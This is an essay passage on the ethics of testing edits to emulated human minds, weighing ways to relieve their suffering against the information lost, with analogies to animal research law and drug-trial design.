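Under *Access*, people should create an advanced digital mind only if they can know what it feels. A mind qualifies if a series of small replacements, each preserving its organization, could in principle turn it into some possible human who functions normally. By the dancing qualia argument, the mind's experiences then can't be very different from that human's. *Monitor* and *Prevent* are the method of tracking a mind's states and blocking any that mark suffering in humans. The makers could block these states by sparing the mind unpleasant events or by changing how it processes them. The method's proposers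 later doubted that it would work for Emma.

The strategy requires less than Chalmers's full principle, because it covers only minds that such a series connects to a human. So it rules out simply removing a pain centre. No normal human has the resulting organization, so the series would break, and nobody could then infer the mind's feelings from its states. The mind might suffer less, or it might suffer in a way that human signs of suffering don't reveal.

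Saad and Bradley wanted to make digital minds safe to create, so their strategy does not suit a test that has to measure low mood.

They recognize that their rule is very restrictive and consider ways to relax it. One is to allow comparison with a wider range of humans, including people who have taken painkillers. This would suit a test of edits, because someone who has taken the drug can describe what it did. Another is to require a match only in coarse outline or in limited circumstances, which might permit a dormant pain centre. But they warn that a human will match even a laptop if the match is coarse enough.

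A bolder idea aims to remove suffering but keep its effects by shifting the whole scale of feeling upwards. Everything would feel better to the emulation than it would to a person, but the order and spacing of its feelings would stay the same. Suppose that a variant's worst day now feels like mild contentment. If the variant still does all it can to escape that day, it is hard to see in what sense it is content. If it no longer tries to escape, the shift has changed its choices.

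They also consider making changes gradually. Engineers might add 1 percent to a mind's memory, accept the result as the new standard for comparison, and repeat. Doubling its memory would take 70 rounds. If each round had an independent 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of breaking the link between organization and known feelings, the link would have only about a 50 percent chance of surviving all 70. Finally, they discuss permitting limited suffering when, for instance, the sufferer has a worthwhile life and benefits from the suffering.

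### Why the evidence is weakest for the worst variants

Saad and Bradley's strategy might still cover a variant with a small edit, because the variant only has to match some possible human, and people already differ in receptor density. But Saad and Bradley define normal functioning to exclude cognitive impairment and psychiatric disorder, so a variant that an edit has left delusional or deeply depressed does not count as functioning normally. The strategy therefore gives the least assurance that relief has worked in the variants that most need it.

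The dancing qualia argument has the same limit. It relies on a rational, attentive person noticing a large change in experience. Chalmers sets aside patients who are blind but insist they can see, on the grounds that when a mind's ways of forming beliefs are impaired, "anything goes." A confused variant's report that it feels fine could be just as unreliable.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a monitor looks for patterns of activity that accompany distress in ordinary people, and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of variants that are not suffering. Among mildly affected variants, 10 percent still suffer after relief, and the monitor detects 95 percent of those. A mildly affected variant that triggers no alarm then has about a 0.6 percent chance of suffering. Among badly failed variants, 50 percent still suffer, and the monitor detects only 60 percent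 of those because their brains no longer work in the usual way. A badly failed variant that triggers no alarm has about a 30 percent chance of suffering.

Nobody could measure that 60 percent directly, because doing so would require another way to tell which of the badly failed variants were suffering.

### Detaching the self from the suffering

In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) propose keeping negative feelings but changing how the mind relates to them. They start from Thomas Metzinger's account, in which a mind suffers when it identifies with a bad state that it cannot escape. They reject removing negative feelings because a mind needs to prefer success to failure, and they reject removing the mind's model of itself because a mind has to treat its experiences as its own.

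Their main suggestion is to train the mind to identify with bare awareness, as some experienced meditators say they do. Bad feelings would still arise and guide behaviour, but there would be nobody to suffer them. They also suggest expanding what the mind identifies with. Many learning systems have one part that acts and another that scores the results, and a mind that identified with both might find a bad score less oppressive. A third option is to switch off the self-model during routine work and restore it for difficult or dangerous choices.

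Agarwal and Edelman leave open whether a mind that identified with bare awareness would perform as well as an ordinary one. Even if it did, a test of an edit also requires the mind to behave as it would have without the relief. They predict that identifying with bare awareness would make a mind more moral and less neurotic. Those changes would be welcome in a finished product, but in a test they could hide the effects of an edit that made people selfish or anxious. The proposed state also resembles asymbolia as Gerrans describes it, in which pain no longer feels like one's own, and Berthier's patients with asymbolia did not behave normally. Switching the self-model off only during routine work would help less than it seems to, because a test of judgment consists largely of difficult choices.

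### Whether an accurate predictor would suffer

If no mitigation is perfect, a team might prefer to predict what variants would do instead of running them. But a prediction that followed a whole mind through time might itself be a mind. Chalmers's principle supports this worry. He argues that a brain's organization would produce experience even if a single clerk kept track of it with marks on paper. A predictor that worked out what each simulated neuron did next, and what followed from that, would have the variant's organization, so making the prediction would amount to running the variant.

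A team rarely needs to predict a variant's behavior in full detail. An insurer can predict how many customers will die next year without following any of their lives, and a statistical model might predict that 30 percent of variants with a certain edit will become depressed without containing anything that resembles a depressed mind. The risk that a predictor does contain something like a mind grows with the range of questions it has to answer. To predict how a particular variant would respond to any remark, on any day, after any history, it would need something that functioned as the variant's mood, memories and hopes.

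Bostrom and Shulman describe an intermediate case. They think a digital actor may be content while playing a character in pain, as a human actor may be. But if the actor works by building a detailed inner model of the character, the model might suffer even though the actor doesn't. If a team asked a powerful AI system to imagine a variant's next two years, the system might also build a model that suffers, and neither the team nor the system would necessarily know.

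Looking up a variant's stored answers does not make it give them again, but someone has to produce the answers first. A table covering every possible sequence of just 100 yes-or-no events would need about 10^30 entries, and if each came from running the variant, producing the table would cause far more suffering than the test it replaced. Recordings are more useful on a small scale. Once a variant has lived through a bad month, any number of researchers can study the record without anyone living through it again, as long as they ask only about things that happened.

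Statistical predictors, like early warning signs, depend on past runs, which provide little evidence about an edit that works in a new way.

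## Test designs that give relief and keep the information

Nobody can reliably predict how an edit that works in a new way will feel, so a team has to test it in awake variants. The team can still choose who gets relief, when, and what to record about it. Some designs relieve only the suffering that the test doesn't need. Others let relief change a variant's mood and recover the lost information from another measure, such as how much relief the variant asks for. Animal and drug researchers already use most of these designs, but nobody has tried any of them on an emulated person.

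### Equal comfort for edited and unedited copies

The simplest design relieves boredom, isolation and fear of the test in every copy, edited or not. Percie du Sert and colleagues similarly recommend giving painkillers to every animal in a stroke experiment, including those that have only a dummy operation and those that show no sign of pain. They would let researchers withhold painkillers in a drug trial only if there is strong, reproducible evidence that every available painkiller interacts with the drug and would compromise the result.

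In a test of an edit, every copy would get the same house, company and workload, and the same account of what will happen. The team could tell each copy truthfully that it has an even chance of carrying the edit. This would keep the edited copies from worrying more than the others, at least until one of them noticed an effect of the edit, such as being able to hold ten digits in memory.

The team should put the comforts in place before the edit. Rats and mice distrust unfamiliar food, so Percie du Sert and colleagues advise getting them used to their recovery diet before surgery. They also advise giving the animals at least a week to settle in after delivery. A copy that wakes in a strange virtual house may also need time to adjust. The team can let one unedited copy settle in, save a snapshot, and start every run from it.

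Companionship is harder to equalize. Mice that have had a stroke are less likely to die if they live with a healthy mouse than with another stroke victim, so the guidelines advise mixing the two in each cage. If every animal in a cage has the same operation, the cage counts as one subject. Likewise, if four edited copies lived together and all became miserable, that would be closer to one result than to four. But in a mixed household, misery can spread to the unedited copies and hide part of the edit's effect. If living with an edited copy lowered an unedited housemate's mood by one point, an edit that lowered mood by three points would appear to lower it by only two. Housing each copy with companions who aren't part of the test would avoid both problems.

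Comfort can also act as a treatment. Percie du Sert and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which rodents recovered better from strokes in "super-enriched" cages, which have extra levels, toys, music and hidden treats. Hawkins and colleagues note that distraction reduces pain in people and animals. Very absorbing company might therefore relieve the low mood caused by an edit, as well as loneliness unrelated to the edit. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg expects some virtual worlds to be too boring and need improvement. The improvements could sensibly stop once unedited copies rate their days about the same as they did before the test.

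### Paired branches from one snapshot

A snapshot lets the edited and unedited copies start from the same moment in the same life. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, likewise forks a saved run into two branches and applies an intervention to one. Both branches use the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. In one example, the branches match exactly through step 4 and diverge at step 5, so the intervention alone accounts for the difference.

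Pairing reduces the number of runs because it cancels whatever the two branches share. If scores in each group have variance σ², and the scores of paired branches have correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The correlation ρ is zero for unrelated copies. At a ρ of 0.9, the variance is a tenth as large, and so is the number of runs needed. The undampened test of judgment that needed 250 copies in each group would need about 25 pairs. Pairing doesn't lessen the suffering of the copies that are run, but nine-tenths fewer copies have to be run, and no information is hidden.

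Sharing a seed is not enough to keep the branches matched. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a simulated epidemic. A standard generator produces random numbers in a fixed order. If person 1 catches the disease, the program uses the second number to set the incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, there is no incubation time to set, so the program uses the second number for person 2 instead. The vaccine can therefore change person 2's outcome, even though nothing in the model connects the two people.

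Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a name for the event, so that the same event always gets the same number. In an emulation, the name might specify a synapse and a millisecond. An edit that added neurons would create new events without changing the random numbers for the old ones. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) tested a similar method on a simulated programme to prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth. With this method, births and maternal deaths were more strongly correlated between paired runs than when the runs only shared a seed.

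A team could check its software with a placebo edit, which uses up extra random numbers but changes nothing in the brain. Any difference between the branches would mean the matching had failed. Someone also has to decide which events in the two branches count as the same. Suppose one branch has lunch with a neighbour and the other, at the same hour, has lunch with a cousin. The random draw that makes the reception warm or cold could be tied to the lunch hour, so that both branches get the same reception, or to the person they meet, so that the receptions may differ. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modelling decision that can't be automated.

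Even with perfect matching, the activity of two brains will soon diverge. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes two runs of a model of one hemisphere with about 3.5 million neurons. The runs had the same parameters and random numbers, but in one, a single neuron in the visual cortex fired one extra spike. The difference reached all 34 areas of the model in under 50 milliseconds. Some networks recover from such disturbances. *Firing rate homeostasis counteracts changes in stability of recurrent neural networks* describes paired runs in which one input spike arrives half a millisecond late. The effect dies out in a stable network, but in a chaotic one the firing patterns diverge.

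These experiments compare spikes, and two branches could differ in every spike yet share a mood for weeks. Nobody knows how long the moods would stay correlated. In an invented example, 70 percent of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between people, and another 20 percent comes from passing circumstances that paired branches share at first. If each pair comes from a different person, ρ starts at 0.9. Once the branches no longer share those circumstances, ρ falls to 0.7, and the team needs about 75 pairs instead of 25. Pairing is therefore most useful for effects that appear early, but it still helps with slow ones unless the edit affects different people very differently.

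### Whether a second copy adds suffering

The number of runs matters ethically only if two suffering copies are worse than one. Bostrom (2006) defends this view, which he calls Duplication, in *Quantity of experience*. On the opposite view, Unification, two brains in identical states share a single experience, so copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Bostrom finds that hard to believe. He adds that if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, and under Unification nobody could then cause any additional pain.

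Zuboff, whom Bostrom cites, argues for Unification. He imagines surgeons swapping two identical brains across an operating table, one small piece at a time. You never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two experiences throughout. But Duplication also has the odd consequence that splitting every wire of a computer lengthwise with an insulator would turn one experience into two. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this as a challenge to the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

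In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether repeating a good emulated life adds value. The repeat might add none, which he calls replication futility, or less than a different life would, which he calls replication inferiority. He argues that whichever is true of identical lives should be nearly true of lives that differ only by small glitches. If this also applies to suffering, the suffering of 200 very similar variants would be less bad than that of 200 strangers in the same state. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that copies with the same commitments have the same interests until they diverge, but allows that theories based on sentience may count each copy separately.

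The dispute makes only a limited difference to a test. An exact repeat of a run gives the team no new data, so there is little reason to make one, and the more runs differ, the weaker the case for counting them as one. Kent's argument might still apply to the early part of a run, when copies with the same edit have barely diverged, but a cautious team would count every run in full.

### One copy first

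The order of testing can also limit how many copies suffer. A team could check the stored structure, try the edit in an animal emulation, briefly run one human copy awake, and only then start a larger group. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company emulates flies, mice and monkeys before it builds Emma. But it then erases Emma's memory and adjusts her parameters whenever she makes a choice it dislikes.

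Drug trials became much stricter about treating one person first after an accident in London in March 2006. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill within a day but survived. The doses were too close together for researchers to see the first man's reaction before treating the others. European guidance issued the following year advises researchers to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

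If an edit caused panic in 60 percent of copies, starting 50 copies together would harm about 30. Running one copy at a time and stopping at the first panic would harm one. Rare harms are much harder to catch this way. If an edit caused panic in only 2 percent of copies, the first copy would not panic 98 percent of the time, and groups of 1, 5 and 25 would all finish without a panic 53 percent of the time.

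In a drug trial, waiting to see how the first volunteer fares works badly for slow harms, because researchers can't watch that person for two years before treating the second. A sped-up emulation could live through those two years in about a week. The first copy would bear the risk of a slow decline alone, but its results would still come from only one brain.

The animal stage has weaknesses too. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose of TGN1412 that the men received. Researchers later found that the antibody's target is present on one type of human immune cell but absent from the same type in those monkeys. An emulated mouse could reveal seizures or a loss of appetite, but not hopelessness about a career. The mouse would be more useful for testing the relief. Hawkins and colleagues suggest designing pilot studies of pain relief so that their data can count towards the main study.

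### Rescue relief as a result

With rescue relief, the team lets a copy's mood fall to a set level and then lifts it. This limits the depth of the suffering but changes what later ratings mean. Statisticians call the start of rescue an intercurrent event, meaning an event after treatment begins that affects how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist. Under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline for drug trials completed in 2019, researchers should decide in advance how to handle such events, because each approach answers a different question.

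The guideline describes five strategies. In an invented test, 40 percent of edited copies would fall from six to two without help. Rescue begins when they reach three and lifts them to five. All the other copies, edited and unedited, stay at six.

| Strategy | What the team compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Final ratings, with or without rescue | Average fall of 0.4 |
| Hypothetical | Final ratings as they would have been without rescue | Average fall of 1.6, if the team estimates them correctly |
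| Composite | How many copies needed rescue | 40% against 0% |
| While on treatment | Last ratings before any rescue | Average fall of 1.2 |
| Principal stratum | Only copies that would not need rescue with or without the edit | No fall |

People who adopt the edit can expect a fall of 0.4 if they will have the same relief available, and 1.6 if they won't. The composite result is the safest to rely on, because it doesn't require guessing what the rescue prevented, and a successful rescue can't make the edit look harmless.

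In a drug trial, the hypothetical strategy uses a statistical model to estimate the ratings patients would have given without rescue. An emulation's operators could observe some of these ratings directly by saving a snapshot of each copy at the moment of rescue and letting a few branches continue without relief. If 40 copies needed rescue, five unrelieved branches would give a rough idea of how far mood would have fallen, and the team would not have to withhold relief from all 40.

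Rescue also complicates tests of judgment, because the edited copies end up with more relief than the unedited ones. Researchers can avoid this by pairing each edited copy with an unedited twin and giving both the same relief whenever the edited copy is rescued. Percie du Sert and colleagues similarly suggest that when one animal needs an extra dose of painkiller, every animal could get it. Matching the relief removes its side effects from the comparison, unless they differ between edited and unedited brains. It doesn't restore the effects that low mood would have had on judgment after the rescue.

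The design also needs a reliable way to tell when a copy is in distress. Hawkins and colleagues say that giving rescue painkillers to arthritic rodents requires a full examination every day, and handling a sore animal can hurt it. Questionnaires are gentler, but copies may exaggerate their distress to get relief.

### Letting the copy control its relief

Hospital patients often control their own morphine after surgery. When they press a button, a pump delivers a small dose and then won't deliver another for several minutes. Trials of other painkillers often measure the drugs' effect by comparing how much of this morphine patients use, since a patient in less pain usually needs less.

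Animals can also dose themselves with painkillers. Danbury and colleagues reported in 2000 that lame broiler chickens ate more feed containing the painkiller carprofen than healthy ones did, and that the lamest birds chose the highest proportion of it. Arthritic rodents kept dosing themselves after their swelling had gone down, which revealed pain that measuring their paws would have missed.

If edited and unedited copies can both take relief whenever they like, their ratings may end up nearly equal. The team can recover the edit's effect by adding back what the relief did:

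fall in mood = gap in ratings + *g* × gap in relief taken,

where *g* is the number of points by which one unit of relief raises mood. Suppose that edited copies take two units a day and rate their days at five, while unedited copies take none and rate theirs at six. If *g* is one, the edit has lowered mood by 1 + 2 = 3 points. The ratings alone would have shown a fall of one.

This works only if the team knows *g* for edited brains. If the edit halves a copy's response to relief, two units lift its mood by one point, and the true fall is two points. The team could check *g* by giving a fixed dose to one of two branches from the same edited copy and comparing their moods.

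Some edits would make the amount of relief a copy takes a misleading measure of how bad it feels. An edit that acts on dopamine might make a copy press the button compulsively, much as some Parkinson's patients gamble, without making it any sadder. Severe depression could have the opposite effect, because an apathetic copy might not bother to press. Hawkins and colleagues similarly warn that an animal in severe pain may be unable to reach the food or water that contains its painkiller. The worst-affected copies could take the least relief, so they would also need automatic rescue.

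The team could learn more about a copy's values by requiring work in exchange for relief. If each dose required ten minutes of dull work, the team could see how much work a copy would do to feel better. But that amount would depend on how bad the copy felt, how much it valued its time and how well it judged the benefit, and the team would need other tests to separate these.

### Graded relief

A team can also give different copies different amounts of relief and work out what would happen with none. In the invented calculation about the memory edit, the true effect on judgment was −0.25, but strong dampening hid nearly all of it. Suppose the team tests edited and unedited copies at 20, 40 and 60 percent of normal affect and finds effects of −0.01, −0.07 and −0.13. Each 20-point increase in affect changes the effect by −0.06. Two more increases would bring it to −0.25 at full affect, and no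 copy has had to experience full affect.

Unedited copies at each level also show what the relief does by itself. This is useful because, as Percie du Sert and colleagues point out, a painkiller's interference with an experiment depends on its dose.

Extrapolation magnifies random error. If dampening doesn't change the noise in the scores and the team divides its copies equally between the three levels, the estimate for full affect has 14.5 times the variance it would have if the same number of copies were tested at full affect. To match the precision of an undampened test with 250 copies per group, the team would need about 3,600 per group. These copies would have 40 percent of normal affect on average, so if suffering simply adds up, the total would be nearly six times as great. Paired branches with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce both group sizes tenfold, to about 360 and 25, so the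 ratio would stay the same. Graded relief can therefore avoid intense suffering, but it increases the total.

It also depends on the effect staying linear up to full affect. In the earlier threshold example, a straight line through the failure rates at a quarter, a half and three quarters of normal affect predicts that judgment will fail in 12 percent of edited copies at full affect, but it actually failed in 84 percent.

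Running a few copies at full affect would expose the mistake. If the team ran five, three or more would fail 97 percent of the time at a true failure rate of 84 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time at a true rate of 12 percent. So even a very small unrelieved group is enough for the team to check whether to trust the line, though not to measure a small effect.

An unrelieved group also helps to show whether the test could have detected a harm. *Uncontrolled pain* makes a similar case for trials of painkillers in farm animals, where a group without pain relief shows whether the researchers' measure can detect relief. The paper also mentions adaptive designs, in which researchers change the plan as results come in. A team could use one to assign fewer new copies to any level of affect at which the edited copies are doing badly.

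### Brief withdrawal of relief

The last design keeps every copy comfortable most of the time and removes the relief for short, randomly timed periods. Drug trials have a version of this called randomized withdrawal, which the FDA describes in its guidance on control groups. Everyone starts on the drug, and then researchers randomly switch some patients to a placebo. A patient whose symptoms return can leave the trial at once, so nobody has to go untreated for long.

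A team could remove relief for three days in every 30. Choosing the days at random would keep the copy from preparing for them and stop the team from picking days when the copy seemed strong. The team would also learn how an edited brain judges and chooses when its mood is low, which they might not learn by lowering an unedited copy's mood.

Three days is enough only if the low mood comes back quickly. Suppose the edit lowers mood by three points without relief, and that *t* days after relief stops, mood has fallen by 3(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) points, where τ measures how slowly the low mood returns. After three days, mood has fallen by 2.3 points if τ is two days, but by only 0.4 if τ is 20 days, which the team may miss. Brief withdrawal would also fail to reveal harms that build up over months, such as lost friendships, because the copy never stays miserable long enough for them to develop.

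Stopping relief can itself cause distress. People who come off antidepressants sometimes have withdrawal symptoms that look like a relapse, which makes this kind of trial hard to interpret. Unedited copies on the same schedule would show how much of the fall comes from stopping the relief. A copy might also come to dread the next withdrawal of relief, even during its comfortable weeks.

Operators could prevent that dread by taking a snapshot, running a side branch from it for three days without relief, and continuing the comfortable copy from the same snapshot. The comfortable copy would have no memory of going without relief, but the branch would have lived through the three days, and the team would have to decide what to do with it. Deleting it would resemble the repeated memory erasure that Emma undergoes, which Bradley and Saad count as part of her mistreatment. *Functional Selves and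 AI Welfare* suggests preserving the contents that make up a self before any deletion, so the team could at least store the branch.

### What each mitigation leaves measurable

The table assumes that edited and unedited copies get the same treatment, except where relief depends on how distressed a copy is. A direct effect is one the edit has without changing mood. Most entries rest on argument or analogy with drugs and animals.

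| Mitigation | Mood | Values | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pain signals from the body | Measurable, except where pain causes it | Mostly measurable | Mostly measurable |
| Disabling a pain centre | Hard to interpret | Uncertain | Uncertain; initiative may fall |
| Turning down emotion | Smaller changes | Direct effects; dampening may itself shift moral choices | Direct effects; thresholds disappear |
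| Raising baseline mood | The fall, if the scale has room | Direct effects | Direct effects |
| Cancelling the edit's effect on mood | Lost | Direct effects | Direct effects |
| Blocking brain states that mark suffering | Mild changes only | Effects of severe distress lost | Effects of severe distress lost |
| Copying an existing drug | Partly hidden | The drug may change them | The drug may change it |
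| Detaching the self from bad feelings | Hard to interpret | Selfishness may be hidden | Effects of anxiety may be hidden |
| Anaesthesia | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Running only the edited circuit | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Predicting instead of running | Only for familiar kinds of edit | Only for familiar kinds of edit | Only for familiar kinds of edit |
| Shortening the run | Early changes | Early changes | Early changes |
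| Stopping on distress | How many copies reach the limit, and when | Until the stop | Until the stop |
| Equal comfort | Measurable, except harms that need strain | Mostly measurable | Mostly measurable |
| Paired branches | Measurable with fewer copies | Measurable with fewer copies | Measurable with fewer copies |
| One copy first | Common harms first, rare ones later | Common changes first | Common changes first |
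| Rescue relief | The need for rescue, and the fall before it | Until rescue; then mainly direct effects | Until rescue; then mainly direct effects |
| Self-controlled relief | From ratings and relief taken together | Direct effects, and partly from the price paid | Mainly direct effects |
| Graded relief | By extrapolation | By extrapolation, unless there is a threshold | By extrapolation, unless there is a threshold |
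| Brief withdrawal | Changes that return quickly | Effects of a brief low mood | Effects of a brief low mood |

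## The argument for withholding relief and its limits

Every design that gives relief leaves some effects unmeasured. Withdrawing relief briefly misses a low mood that takes weeks to return, and graded relief can miss an effect that appears only at full distress. To observe such effects, a team has to let some variants suffer without relief. Animal researchers do this under the necessity exception, which lets them withhold pain relief when giving it would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

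### The necessity exception in law

The American version dates from a 1985 amendment to the Animal Welfare Act. The U.S. Code requires laboratories to minimize animals' pain and distress, but it lets them withhold painkillers, anaesthesia and euthanasia "when scientifically necessary", for "only the necessary period of time." It also calls for standards against paralysing an animal without anaesthetizing it, which would leave the animal unable to show that it is in pain.

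The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces the act and sorts research animals into reporting categories. Category D is for animals whose pain researchers treated. Category E is for animals that experienced more than slight or momentary pain or distress without drugs to relieve it, because the drugs would have interfered with the research. Examples include infection studies that continue without medical care after the animals fall ill, and painful stimuli that an animal can't escape. The laboratory's ethics committee must approve the work, and the laboratory must explain in its annual report why it gave no relief.

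The reporting rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) is looser than the statute. It covers any case in which drugs "would have adversely affected" the procedures, the results or their interpretation. But relief can change a result without making it impossible to obtain. In the invented calculation about judgment, halving affect shrank the measured harm, but a large enough test could still have detected it. Withholding relief was therefore necessary only if the team could not run enough subjects.

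The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) has a similar exception but also limits how much suffering is allowed. It requires painkillers for an animal that may suffer once its anaesthetic wears off, provided that relief is compatible with the purpose of the procedure. But member states must forbid any procedure that causes severe suffering that is likely to last and "cannot be ameliorated." A safeguard clause in the directive's *Final Provisions* still lets a member state provisionally allow such a procedure for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons.

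Neither law covers software, so neither would require a team with an emulated person to give relief or permit the team to withhold it.

### How often researchers leave pain untreated

Carbone found that roughly 7 to 9 percent of the animals used were in Category E, according to official American reports for 2002 to 2009. The annual number had fallen to about 76,000 in 2008 and 2009, from about 100,000 a decade or more earlier. USDA's *Annual Report Summary* (2025) gives 55,560 for fiscal 2024, or 8.5 percent of the animals used, and the *Annual Report Summary* (2026) gives 48,436 for fiscal 2025, or 7.7 percent.

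So the number has fallen by more than a third since 2009, but the share has hardly changed. Laboratories had to report birds for the first time in 2024, according to *U.S. Animal Use in Labs Drops Nearly 10% in 2024*, by the campaign group NAVS, and few birds are in Category E. Excluding birds, the 2025 share is 8.4 percent. The number therefore seems to have fallen mainly because laboratories use fewer of the animals the law covers, rather than because they relieve pain more often.

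These figures are a poor measure of how much pain goes untreated. They leave out laboratory-bred mice and rats, and Carbone estimates that the act covers less than 1 percent of research mammals. An animal given an anaesthetic for surgery but no painkiller afterwards once counted as treated, but many laboratories would now put it in Category E. In 2025, about one in four hamsters used was in Category E, compared with about one in sixty dogs and one in sixty primates. The reports don't show whether the difference is due to the experiments hamsters are used for or to people's greater sympathy for dogs and primates.

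### Five claims

A team that wants to withhold relief from a variant has to defend five claims:

1. The information matters enough to justify making someone suffer.
2. The team can't get the information while giving relief.
3. A test without relief would provide it.
4. The suffering is in proportion to what the team would learn, and below any absolute limit.
5. The team may use this subject in this way.

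The team may withhold relief for as long as the test requires, but only if all five are true. Carbone argues that such decisions require facts, such as how much a painkiller alters the data, as well as values, such as how much pain a finding is worth. Carbone also wants both expressed in numbers, because a team can't apply the rule "treat pain when possible" until somebody decides how much lost data makes treatment impossible.

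### An edit for 10,000 copies

Information about an edit is valuable if it changes what people do with the edit. If a company will release the edit regardless of the test results, the variants in the test suffer for nothing.

Here is an invented case in which the information does matter. An edit has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it passes its test, 10,000 copies will run with it for a year. A test without relief would catch a harmful edit 90 percent of the time, but a test with relief would catch it only 40 percent of the time. With no test at all, the expected harm would be 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy living with the harm for a year. Testing reduces this to

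with relief: 1,000 × (1 − 0.4) = 600 copy-years

without relief: 1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 100 copy-years.

Giving relief during the test therefore adds 500 expected copy-years of harm after it. The test itself consists of 50 runs of 30 days, or about 4 copy-years. The edit makes variants miserable only if it is harmful, which has a 10 percent chance, so the expected harm during the test is about 0.4 copy-years.

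The gap is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter, but some of the assumptions do. A 30-day run can catch 90 percent of harmful edits only if the harm appears quickly. If low mood took an average of two years to set in, as in the earlier calculation about short runs, only about 4 percent of eventual cases would appear in the first 30 days, and the team would gain very little by withholding relief.

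The company could also release the edit more cautiously, starting with 100 copies and withdrawing the edit if they are doing badly after a month. Relief during the test would then add only about 0.4 copy-years of expected harm, about the same as the expected suffering in the unrelieved test. But those first 100 copies would in effect be test subjects. They might be in a better position than the variants in a laboratory if they chose the edit, hoped to benefit from it and could have it removed.

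Doubt about whether emulations can feel applies equally to the copies in the test and the copies that get the edit later, so it doesn't change the comparison. If the edit is for living people, the doubt applies only to the copies in the test, which strengthens the case for testing without relief.

### Abandoning the edit

The company could drop the edit instead of releasing it, and then nobody would suffer from it during a test or afterwards. The company itself would cause the 500 copy-years of harm, so preventing them can't by itself justify making variants suffer. Similarly, someone who plans to drive a car with doubtful brakes can't justify a dangerous brake test by pointing to the pedestrians it would save, if leaving the car in the garage would save them too.

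To answer this, the company has to show that the edit is worth having. If the edit is harmless, all 10,000 copies benefit for a year, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 copy-years. The table leaves out false alarms and the small amount of suffering in the tests.

| Choice | Expected harm (copy-years) | Expected benefit (copy-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the edit | 0 | 0 |
| Test with relief, release if it passes | 600 | 9,000 |
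| Test without relief, release if it passes | 100 | 9,000 |

If harms and benefits simply add up, releasing the edit after an unrelieved test is better than abandoning it when a year of the benefit offsets at least 1.1 percent of a year of the harm. After a relieved test, the threshold is 6.7 percent. If the benefit falls between these two figures, the edit is worth releasing only if the team withholds relief during the test. Below 1.1 percent, the company should abandon the edit.

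Many people would reject this way of adding up gains and losses, because it lets small gains for thousands of healthy people outweigh the misery of a few variants who gain nothing. They might accept it for an edit that treats dementia but not for one that lets a healthy person hold ten digits in memory instead of seven. Abandonment is the strongest objection to withholding relief when the edit is a luxury, but it is much weaker when people are already suffering without the edit.

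A company might reply that if it holds back, less ethical rivals will release something worse and win the market. Bradley and Saad discuss this defence for the company that builds Emma. They answer that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the sake of their own group, so the default response to such claims should be scepticism. The defence also tends to be self-fulfilling, because if every company mistreats its emulations in the expectation that the others will, the race that each one fears will happen. Bradley and Saad concede that this may not refute the defence completely, but they think a company in the lead has a special duty not to start such a race.

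### Whether relief is really the obstacle

In some experiments, relief defeats the purpose. Carbone gives the example of a trial of new arthritis painkillers, in which one group of animals must go untreated for comparison. A test of whether an edit causes low mood is similar, because relief would directly affect the mood being measured.

Most cases are less clear, because untreated pain can distort results too. Carbone recommends that nobody rule out painkillers without first investigating what the pain does. A team testing edits would also have to show that none of the designs that provide relief and still yield the needed information would work, including rescue relief and paired branches. A plausible account of how relief might interfere isn't enough to justify withholding it.

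The use of anaesthetics in research casts doubt on the claim that relief is impossible. Anaesthetics also interfere with experiments, because they have wide and long-lasting effects on an animal's body, but almost no committee would approve surgery on a conscious animal to avoid this. Researchers standardize the anaesthetic, add control animals and accept the remaining interference. Carbone suggests treating painkillers after surgery the same way, always requiring some relief and accepting some effect on the results. "Necessary" would then mean necessary for an experiment that society is willing to allow, rather than for the most precise experiment possible.

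A rule for emulations could likewise require some relief in every run, but it would interfere with experiments more than the rule on anaesthesia does. A surgeon who studies how a heart recovers loses some precision by anaesthetizing the animal, while a team that relieves low mood may lose the finding it needs. The rule would therefore be easy to accept for tests of memory but hard for a final test of whether an edit is safe to release.

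Scientists sometimes also withhold relief to keep new results comparable with old ones. Carbone calls this a legitimate wish but points out that staff, housing and animal genetics change between experiments anyway. This reason is even weaker for emulations, because if an old test used no relief, the team could start a new unedited copy from the same snapshot, give it relief, and compare the edited copies with it.

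Even when relief would hide an effect, a test without relief might miss it too, for instance because the group is too small. Before withholding relief, a team should have to state what size of harm its test could detect and how much withholding relief would improve detection. If relief lowered detection from 45 percent to 40 percent, instead of from 90 to 40, the extra harm in the example would be 50 copy-years rather than 500. The test might still be worth running, but the case for withholding relief would depend entirely on whether a guess about a difference of five percentage points was right.

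### Upper limits

Four copy-years of suffering could mean fifty variants each miserable for a month, or one variant in agony for four years. Because the total is the same in both cases, many people want a limit on how much any one subject can suffer. Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia propose one for animals in *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2019). They rule out prolonged severe suffering except in rare and extraordinary cases, and also require that research be valuable enough to justify its harms and cause no unnecessary harm.

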